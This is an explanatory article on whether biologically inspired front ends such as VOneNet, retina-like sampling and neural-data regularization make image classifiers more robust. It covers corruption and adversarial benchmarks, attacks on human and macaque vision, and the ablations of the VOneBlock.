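# Biologically inspired front ends and neural-data regularization for robust vision models

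## What do robustness and brain-likeness mean for a vision model?

Biologically inspired front ends and neural-data regularization are methods for making image-recognition networks more reliable by borrowing from animal visual systems. A front end is a network's first processing stage, which here imitates the retina or the early visual cortex. Neural-data regularization adds a term to the training objective that pushes the network's internal responses towards responses recorded from a brain. Related work changes how a network samples an image, so that detail is fine at a point of gaze and coarser further out, as in the eye. All of this work is motivated by a gap between people and machines. A network can name objects very well in clean photographs and still fail when someone adds fog, photographs a chair from an odd angle, or changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

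Whether biology narrows that gap depends on how we define "robust" and "brain-like". Researchers measure both in several ways, and the results often conflict.

### The networks and the visual system

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so a filter with a stripe of positive weights beside a stripe of negative ones gives a large output wherever the image has an edge of that orientation. The network then applies a nonlinearity, which typically sets negative outputs to zero. Later layers apply new filters to the outputs of earlier ones, and the grid of outputs shrinks along the way, so each unit in a later layer covers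 a larger part of the image. The last layer gives one score (a logit) per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the patches' lists, with weights that depend on the image. Distant regions can therefore interact from the first layer, whereas a CNN's first filters combine only neighbouring pixels.

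Training is much the same for both. A loss function scores how wrong the outputs are, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss (how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight), and the weights are adjusted to lower the loss. The same algorithm can compute the gradient for the pixels instead of the weights, which makes most attacks possible.

In primates, visual processing begins in the retina, whose output cells respond mainly to contrast between a small spot and its surroundings. Their signals pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1), where many cells respond to edges of a particular orientation at a particular place. The ventral stream, the chain of areas that supports object recognition, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Responses in IT depend much more on what the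 object is than responses in V1 do.

### Corruptions and natural shifts

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of common corruptions. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression. For each type, a model's score is the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN. The average over the 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a CNN that serves as the baseline in much of this literature, scores 76.7. Researchers are meant to keep these corruptions out of training, because the benchmark tests how well a model handles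 corruptions it was not trained on.

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lower score does not by itself show that it is more robust. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption causes, the newer architectures did slightly worse than AlexNet.

Under natural distribution shift, the test images differ from the training images but have not been artificially modified. ObjectNet shows household objects against random backgrounds, in random rotations and from random viewpoints. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure. Terminology varies, and the survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) classes weather and lighting as distribution shift but puts sensor noise in a separate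 category. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) makes a clearer distinction, between modified and unmodified images.

Taori and colleagues also dealt with the problem of clean accuracy in a more general way. Across 78 ordinary ImageNet models, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on a shifted set almost perfectly. A model therefore deserves credit only for what it achieves above that trend. They define effective robustness as

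ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. Take a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy. But suppose the trend predicts 70% for the first and 80% for the second: then the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second of −4. A method can also raise ρ simply by ruining clean accuracy, so the same authors ask for a gain in relative robustness too, meaning that shifted accuracy itself has to rise.

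### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes for one image and one model. The usual definition bounds its size with a norm. For an image x with label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

L is the model's loss and ε is the budget. The choice of p determines how the attacker can distribute the change across the image. The L∞ norm caps the change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm caps the square root of the summed squared changes, and the L1 norm caps the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 and L1 norms therefore allow large changes to a few pixel values.

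Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 1/255 can therefore move each value by one step, so a 120 can become a 119 or a 121. Nobody would see a change that small, but the attacker can change all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image at once and choose each direction to do the most harm. Budgets differ a lot between papers, which makes their results hard to compare. Robustness benchmarks for ImageNet often use 4/255. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, went no higher than 1/255 because they wanted a wide spread of scores among models with no special defence.

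Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy on images degraded in ways that don't depend on the model. They define adversarial robustness as its worst-case accuracy under changes tailored to it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for that worst case. It is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's own gradients. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step under an L∞ budget as

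xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. At each step, the attack moves every value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value.

The same paper formulates adversarial training as two nested optimizations. The inner one finds the perturbation that maximizes the loss, and the outer one adjusts the weights to minimize the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, this means running a few PGD steps on each batch and training on the result, which takes a lot of computation. Adversarial training remains the standard baseline for other defences.

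Attacks that follow gradients can fail even when adversarial perturbations exist, a problem called gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies the term to any defence that makes the gradient useless, whether or not the designer intended it. The gradient may, for example, be tiny, noisy or point the wrong way. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an example. If a network's logits are very large, its confidence rounds to 100%, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the gradient without changing the network's answers, and the apparent robustness drops.

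Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's logits are rescaled. The other two are FAB, another white-box attack, and Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, and for 13 of them they measured robust accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure.

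Measured robustness depends on the choice of attack, even when a defence genuinely works. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and attacked it with perturbations of up to 4/255. Its accuracy was 44.5% against a single gradient step, 38.7% against 100 steps of PGD and 34.1% against AutoAttack.

### Why a gain on one test need not carry over

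*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two versions trained for robustness. One used adversarial training, and the other trained on noise patterns optimized to cause errors and on images with altered textures. The paper tested the models against PGD attacks with L∞ budgets up to 1/255, along with L2 and L1 versions.

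| ResNet-50 version | Clean images | Common corruptions | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Noise and texture training | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

Each defence helped a great deal against the kind of damage it was built for. Against the other kind, noise and texture training barely helped, and adversarial training made performance worse.

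Spatial frequency is part of the explanation. Fine detail in an image is high-frequency, and broad changes of light and dark are low-frequency. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training and training with random noise both make a network rely more on low frequencies. This helps against noise and many kinds of blur, which mostly affect fine detail, but hurts on fog and contrast changes, which alter the broad structure. They cite an earlier result in which adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29% on a benchmark of small images. They got the same pattern of gains and losses just by putting a low-pass filter, which blurs the image, in front of the network.

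The frequency account has limits. Training a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog lowered its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%.

Natural distribution shifts differ in kind, so the same training can improve accuracy on one and reduce it on another. In tests by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet from 17.9% to 9.1% but raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 35.4% to 40.3%. They suggest that adversarial training favours shape over texture, which helps with cartoons and paintings but does little for unusual viewpoints.

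The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 204 models by Taori and colleagues. Among models with robust training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), and effective robustness to PGD attacks showed essentially no correlation with it (r = −0.05). Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for today's large pretrained networks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still reports results for corruptions, natural shifts and PGD separately. Because robustness on one test may not carry over to another, a claim that a brain-inspired change "improves robustness" is incomplete without the name of the test.

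### Two ways to compare a model with a brain

To measure a model's neural predictivity, researchers start with recordings, usually from macaque monkeys, of how neurons respond to a set of images. They show the same images to the model and fit a regression that predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of one layer's outputs. They then test the regression on images left out of the fit. The score is the share of the variation in the neurons' responses to those images that the regression predicts, often adjusted for how much a neuron's response to the same image varies from trial to trial.

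For V1, Dapello and colleagues used 102 neurons, 450 images of textures and noise, and 10-fold cross-validation. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* reports that the fifth of a CNN's 16 convolutional layers predicted V1 responses best, accounting for 51.6% of the explainable variance, compared with 31% for the first layer. Areas further along the ventral stream are best matched by deeper layers. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved with a stimulus-computable model of the ventral visual stream* reports that the earlier half of a CNN's layers predicted V4 better and the later half predicted IT better.

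This rough agreement in order is one reason people take CNNs seriously as models of the ventral stream. But because the regression can reweight the model's outputs, a high score shows only that they contain the information needed to predict neural responses in a simple form, and it doesn't require any single unit to behave like a single neuron.

Representational similarity analysis avoids the fitting step by comparing which images produce similar activity in the brain and in the model. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets out the procedure. For every pair of images, researchers compute the dissimilarity between the two patterns of activity across the recorded neurons, for example as one minus their correlation. They do the same for the model's units, then check whether the two tables of dissimilarities put the pairs in the same order.

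With a cat, a dog and a car there are only three pairs. The numbers here are invented:

| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model A's values are all lower than the brain's, but they are in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. In Model B, the dog and the car are the most similar pair, perhaps because both stood on grass, and the rank correlation is 0.5. Three pairs are too few to support a conclusion in a real study, but a set of 92 images gives 4,186. The method compares only the tables, so it works across very different kinds of measurement. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with both brain scans of human IT and cell recordings from monkey IT.

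Brain-Score, a public platform, collects many such comparisons. Hoak and colleagues counted 106 benchmarks and 434 scored models. The benchmarks cover neural recordings, human behaviour, and "engineering" tasks, some of which measure accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar images. An average over all the benchmarks therefore partly measures robustness, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to test whether brain-like models are more robust.

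### The hypothesis behind the three routes

A network can fit the ImageNet labels in many different ways. Yin and colleagues trained networks on images containing only the finest detail, which were nearly invisible to people, and the networks still got above 50% accuracy. Features like these work well on the standard test but are useless once noise covers them, and ordinary training does nothing to discourage a network from using them. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to favor one solution among the many that fit its training data. The hypothesis behind brain-inspired robustness is that primate vision has useful biases that standard training does not find.

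Researchers have three main ways to bring those biases into a model. The first is to use a fixed, hand-designed input stage, as in VOneNet, a CNN whose first layers simulate V1. The second is to copy the eye's uneven sampling. The third is to train the network on neural recordings, in the hope that they contain useful constraints nobody knows how to write down.

A gain in robustness would not by itself show that imitating the brain helped. A simulated retina or V1 filters the image, and some versions add noise, but engineers can do both without any biology. The low-pass filter that Yin and colleagues tried also improved accuracy on noise and blur, so a gain should be credited to a front end's biological design only if the front end does better than a simple blur.

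## Is biological vision itself robust to adversarial perturbations?

Primate vision is only partly robust to adversarial perturbations, although the case for copying it assumes that it lacks the weaknesses of networks. People and monkeys resist perturbations computed from ordinary networks very well, but they do much worse against those computed from a model that behaves more like the primate visual system. Nobody has yet managed to attack a brain as thoroughly as anyone can attack a network.

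Researchers report these perturbations in different units, but their sizes can be compared as L2 norms for a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.5, so the common benchmark budget of 4/255 corresponds to about 6. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) estimates that the L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

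### Perturbations computed from ordinary networks

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, showed the same altered images to monkeys, people and CNNs. They altered human faces towards monkey faces, monkey faces towards human faces, and noise patterns towards human faces. They measured each change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change in pixel value on the 0–255 scale, and tested ten levels from 200 to 800, which correspond to L2 norms of roughly 21 to 43.

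One set of images, generated by a standard attack on an ensemble of 14 CNNs, had almost no effect on monkey neurons or on people, even at the highest level. This is good evidence for the usual claim that biological vision is robust to adversarial perturbations.

Other methods worked better. The simplest blended the picture with a real face from the target category. Another used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of image into another. A third attacked a CNN fitted to the responses of 22 face-selective neurons, as a substitute for the monkey's brain. To measure success in monkeys, Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize a picture's category from activity in the face-selective parts of IT in two macaques, then counted how many altered pictures it put in the target category. Human volunteers saw each picture for about a second and chose a category. The success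 rates below are for the best method at the highest level.

| Change | Monkey neurons | People | MSE that fools people half the time | MSE that fools CNNs half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% | 750 | 2.1 |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% | 550 | 4.3 |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 94% | 70 | 5,310 |

For the two changes between kinds of face, people tolerated an MSE more than 100 times larger than CNNs did. Because MSE is a squared distance, this is about an 11-fold to 19-fold gap in L2 distance. Yuan and colleagues say this probably overestimates the true gap, because they could optimize an attack on a CNN much more easily than one on a primate.

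Some of the other figures are easy to misread. The 69% for monkey neurons means little, because plain blurring and noise also made the classifier mistake monkey faces for human ones. The 70 in the last row is an extrapolation below the levels tested. The 5,310 mostly shows that the attack on the CNNs got stuck, since swapping the noise for a real face would have needed only about 1,880.

### Small effects on human choices

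Perturbations computed from networks influence people slightly, if the task is sensitive enough to detect the effect. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing. Participants chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. An ensemble of ten CNNs was used to compute the perturbations, with an added input layer that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by 32/255, an L2 norm of about 49.

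As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the image. People made more mistakes with the aligned version than with the flipped one. In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the targeted category more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognise.

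The effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which people made between 4 and 9 percentage points more errors than with the upside-down control. With no time limit, people generally saw the original category. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may make people robust. Or people may remain vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using a network without feedback.

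Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same picture side by side, each perturbed towards a different category, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat, although the picture was not of a cat. With changes of only 2/255, people chose the version perturbed towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3%. When people were asked to name what was in a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16/255.

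That comparison is fairer than most because the attack was built without direct access to either the people or the network tested. But the network was probably much more similar to the networks used to build the attack than a brain is, so the difference between 52% and 85.3% doesn't isolate human robustness.

Researchers also disagree about whether people see in adversarial images what networks see. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, concluded that people can predict the labels networks give, even for pictures that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial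 features such as colour.

### Attacks aimed at single sites in macaque cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, aimed their attacks at the brain directly and kept them much smaller. They recorded from 21 sites in macaque IT, where a site is the spot around one electrode and usually picks up several neurons. For site i, they defined sensitivity as

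s̃ᵢ(ε) = (1/σᵢ) · E[ max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ], over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here rᵢ(x) is the site's response to image x, and E is the average over images. Dividing by σᵢ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean images, lets us compare a neuron's firing rate with an artificial unit's output.

Finding the maximum requires searching with a model of the sites' responses. Guo and colleagues began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and added a layer to predict responses at the 21 sites. They ran PGD on this model to find perturbations that should raise or lower a site's response, showed the perturbed pictures to the monkey, and retrained the model on the recorded responses. They repeated this cycle over six days.

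IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than penultimate-layer units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those in two adversarially trained networks. The measured IT sensitivity is a lower bound, because a better model of the sites could only have produced stronger perturbations.

The changes in firing were large. Guo and colleagues identified each site's most and least preferred ImageNet categories, then perturbed pictures from the least preferred one. Perturbations with an average L2 norm of about 4 raised the response to the level of the preferred category. At a norm of 10, the sites fired at about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred natural category. In a separate test, people trying to detect perturbations with a norm of 1 were right 51% of the time, where chance was 50%. Perturbations that people can hardly see can therefore change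 the firing of neurons in a high visual area.

### Stronger attacks on people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo then tested whether people's judgements are sensitive too. They computed perturbations from four versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and three with different strengths of adversarial training. They showed each perturbed image for 200 milliseconds to volunteers, who chose among nine animal categories. They focused on perturbations with L2 norms up to 30, a range in which random noise does not stop people from recognizing objects.

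Perturbations from the standard network had very little effect on people's answers. When the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers at a norm of 30 differed from the original category. When these perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against a chance level of 11%. Blending in a real picture of the target under the same budget had no effect. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

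Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also ran the same pictures through a second network of the same type, trained from a different random start. People needed about twice as much perturbation as this network to show the same disruption, so they were still more robust than the adversarially trained network, but by a much smaller margin than the standard attacks suggest.

A perturbation with a norm of 30, spread evenly, changes every pixel value by about 20/255, five times the usual benchmark budget. Guo and colleagues point to earlier work showing that an attacker with a norm above 20 can fool people just by pasting in an object. The blending control makes that explanation less likely here, but the volunteers may not have been wrong, since "bird" is a reasonable answer if a perturbation puts a convincing bird over a dog.

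On ordinary benchmarks, once a network is robust enough, some successful attacks on it apparently work by changing what the image shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people and GPT-4 classified 2,629 small images on which AutoAttack had defeated a highly robust network. The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the clean versions, and the research team judged 727 of the images invalid because they showed no clear object or clearly showed the wrong one. This evidence is limited because there were only three human participants, all of them members of the team.

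### How neurons can be sensitive while decisions are stable

Perception seems robust even though the neurons behind it are easy to disturb, which Guo and colleagues call an apparent paradox. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than it looks, or that the brain corrects the resulting errors across a population of neurons.

The second idea needs no special mechanism. As an invented example, suppose a decision depends on the average of 1,000 neurons that vary independently, each with standard deviation σ. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.03σ. An attack that raises one neuron by 5σ and leaves the others unchanged disrupts that neuron, but it raises the average by only 0.005σ, too little to affect the decision much. An attack that raises every neuron by just 0.2σ raises the average by more than six times its standard deviation, which can change the decision even though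 each neuron looks stable.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) argue in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. They think the paradox arises only if a few IT neurons encode an object's category on their own. They also assume that the monkey was not fooled, which the experiment didn't test.

A later experiment shows that attacks can be this selective. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) picked one IT site out of seven and computed perturbations to excite it without affecting the other six. For three such targets, the response rose by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations on average, while responses at the other sites typically stayed close to normal. The pictures looked almost unchanged. However, IT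 has around 10 million neurons, and we don't know how the unrecorded ones responded. The experiment also didn't test what the monkeys perceived.

A decision draws on many neurons, so an attack on one of them needn't change it. Perturbations with larger norms can still affect decisions, as the human results show.

### Why attacks on a brain are weaker

An attacker can compute an artificial network's exact gradient and use it thousands of times. Guo and colleagues attacked each artificial unit 100 times, with 250 steps per attack. No one can compute the gradient of a brain, so attacks on it must use a substitute model, whose errors limit how well they work. Improving the substitute between the second and sixth days of recording increased the neural effect of the smallest perturbations 2.7-fold.

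How well a substitute model predicts neurons' responses to ordinary pictures is a poor guide to how well it can control them. In the conference abstract *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment*, a standard and an adversarially robust ResNet-50 predicted IT responses almost equally well, but images made with the robust one controlled the neurons far more precisely. Another abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, notes that models that fail at control tend to produce fine, high-frequency changes that have less effect on neurons. Substitute models can also be fragile to imperceptible perturbations themselves, as *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) found for models fitted to brain scans.

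Even with a good substitute model, imperfect fitting to the recorded sites makes an attack much less precise. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues simulated a monkey using units from their own model, so only the mapping to the recorded sites had to be learned. With as much data as all of ImageNet, the attack was still five times less precise than predicted.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, show how much direct targeting matters. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Four networks each matched people's choices 65% to 72% of the time on pictures designed around other networks, but only 49% to 51% of the time, which is chance, on pictures designed around the network itself. Individual people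 may have similar weaknesses, but no one can search for them in this way. A failed attack on a person is therefore weak evidence of robustness, much like a failed PGD attack on a network that masks its gradients.

### Neural recordings as a teacher

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that training a standard network on neural data could improve it a great deal if its units became as stable as IT sites, but adversarial training already achieves that much. To do better, a network would have to learn something about how the whole population of neurons supports a decision. Lonnqvist and colleagues doubt that recordings from a small number of them capture much of this.

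The choice of images also matters, because a network can match every recorded response to clean images and still change its own responses greatly when those images are slightly altered. Yuan and colleagues fitted models to neurons' responses to clean faces, and the models predicted the neurons' responses to altered faces poorly.

Human judgments contain information that adversarial training does not capture. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that they had not used to generate their images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, and networks with higher adversarial accuracy did not match people more closely. This evidence comes from human choices, so it doesn't show that recordings from monkey brains would close the gap.

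## What does a simulated primary visual cortex at the input add?

Putting a simulated V1 at the front of a network makes it much harder to fool with very small adversarial perturbations, but raises its accuracy on common corruptions by only a percentage point or two. Most of the adversarial gain depends on random noise that the simulation adds to its own outputs. Researchers disagree about how closely the filters must match the real V1, partly because the answer differs between attacks and corruptions.

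The best-known model of this kind is VOneNet. Dapello and colleagues designed it after noticing that networks which predict V1 responses well also tend to resist weak adversarial attacks. They replaced the first block of layers in an ordinary CNN with a simulation of V1 called the VOneBlock. The VOneBlock's filters stay fixed while the rest of the network trains on ImageNet as usual.

### Inside the VOneBlock

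The VOneBlock has three stages: filters, a nonlinearity and noise. Each filter is a Gabor function, a pattern of stripes that fades out with distance from its centre:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp[−½(x′²/σ₁² + y′²/σ₂²)] · cos(2πf x′ + φ),

with x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The cosine produces stripes with orientation θ and spatial frequency f, and the phase φ determines where the light and dark stripes fall. The exponential makes the pattern fade over a distance σ₁ across the stripes and σ₂ along them. These distances are n₁ and n₂ light-dark cycles, so σ₁ = n₁/f and σ₂ = n₂/f.

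Dapello and colleagues treat a 224-pixel image as covering 8 degrees of visual angle, or 28 pixels per degree. A filter with a frequency of 4 cycles per degree therefore has stripes that repeat every 7 pixels. If n₁ is 0.5, the filter fades with a σ₁ of 3.5 pixels.

The standard model has 512 of these filters. It samples their orientations, frequencies and sizes from distributions that physiologists measured in primate V1, and only the phase is sampled uniformly. The filters vary far more in size and frequency than those a CNN learns. Each covers 25 × 25 pixels, compared with 7 × 7 in ResNet-50. Each filter processes one colour channel, and the VOneBlock applies it at 56 × 56 positions across the image.

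Half of the filters feed simple cells, which keep positive outputs and set negative ones to zero. The other half feed complex cells. A complex cell combines a quadrature pair, meaning two filters that are identical except that their phases differ by a quarter of a cycle:

C = √((s₀² + s₉₀²)/2).

Suppose a matching set of stripes drifts across the image. The output s₀ rises and falls as A cos t, while s₉₀ follows A sin t. Because cos² t + sin² t = 1, the complex cell's output stays at A/√2. Unlike a simple cell, it therefore responds equally to stripes of a certain orientation and frequency wherever their light and dark parts fall.

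The last stage is noise. A neuron in V1 responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the variance of its spike count is roughly equal to the mean. The VOneBlock copies this by scaling its outputs to match the average response of real V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, which is 0.324 spikes. It then adds an independent random number to each unit, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance equals that unit's response. For a unit at the average, the standard deviation is

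√0.324 ≈ 0.57,

so the noise is nearly twice as large as the signal. The neurons also fire about 0.073 spikes in the same period without any stimulus, which leaves only 0.25 spikes that depend on the picture.

A single unit is therefore very unreliable, although the network can average over many units. Networks built with a 200-millisecond window performed about the same as those built with the 25-millisecond window, even though the longer window doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, with a mean response of 1.38 spikes and a standard deviation of 1.17.

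A trained transition layer connects the simulated visual cortex to the rest of the network. It is a 1 × 1 convolution, so at each position it computes 64 weighted sums of the 512 outputs without mixing in neighbouring positions. This provides the 64 input channels that ResNet-50's later layers need.

### A large adversarial gain and a small corruption gain

The main comparison is between a standard ResNet-50 and VOneResNet50, which has the VOneBlock at the front and the same training procedure.

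| Model | Clean images | Common corruptions | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |

The VOneBlock raises accuracy under white-box attack by 34.7 points, nearly to the 52.3% that the adversarially trained network reaches in the same tests. It also reduces clean accuracy much less than adversarial training does and requires no attacks during training. AlexNet and CORnet-S, a CNN modelled on the ventral stream, also improved with a VOneBlock. However, these attacks are weak, with L∞ perturbations of at most 1/255, and results against stronger ones are much less favourable.

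Adding a simulated V1 improves accuracy on corrupted images by 1.2 points. A model trained on noise and altered textures, without a simulated V1, reached 52.6% on the same test. The 18-point improvement on "perturbations" that Dapello and colleagues report is the average of the gain on corruptions and the gain on adversarial attacks, and about 97% of it comes from the attacks.

The front end reduces the accuracy lost to corruption. ResNet-50 loses 36.8 points between clean and corrupted images, while VOneResNet50 loses 31.7. But VOneResNet50 is also 3.9 points less accurate on clean images, so its accuracy on corrupted images is only slightly higher, and that is the figure that mainly matters to someone who has to recognize objects in such images.

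The small average also hides large gains and losses. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images and from 26.1% to 35.7% on images blurred as if by frosted glass. It fell from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% under reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter had similar effects, so much of this could come from filtering that isn't specific to V1.

A later replication gave almost the same result. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) retrained a slightly modified VOneResNet50 with filters for finer detail. It scored 72.9% on clean images. On corrupted images it scored 40.4%, compared with about 39% for their ResNet-50. Average accuracy on five datasets of cartoons, drawings and other renditions rose from 33.4% to 37.1%. Most of the gain came from drawings, where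 accuracy rose from 20.9% to 30.5%, while accuracy on sketches did not improve.

The same experiments compared the VOneBlock with PRIME, a data-augmentation method that applies random transformations to the training images. PRIME raised ResNet-50's corruption accuracy to 52.6% and slightly improved its clean accuracy, to 76.0%. Adding the VOneBlock to PRIME raised corruption accuracy by another 0.8 points, to 53.4%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. The simulated V1 is therefore hardly worth adding for corruption robustness alone if a good augmentation method is available.

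### Which parts matter

To find out where the gains come from, Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the full VOneResNet50.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
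| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Uniform instead of measured distributions | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Noise is the VOneBlock's most distinctive biological feature, and it contributes far more to adversarial robustness than any other. Without it, white-box accuracy is 20.5%, only about 4 points above the ordinary ResNet-50. But the noise-free network does better than the one with noise on clean images (74.3%) and on corruptions (41.5%), so it is the best VOneBlock in this comparison for someone who doesn't expect an attacker.

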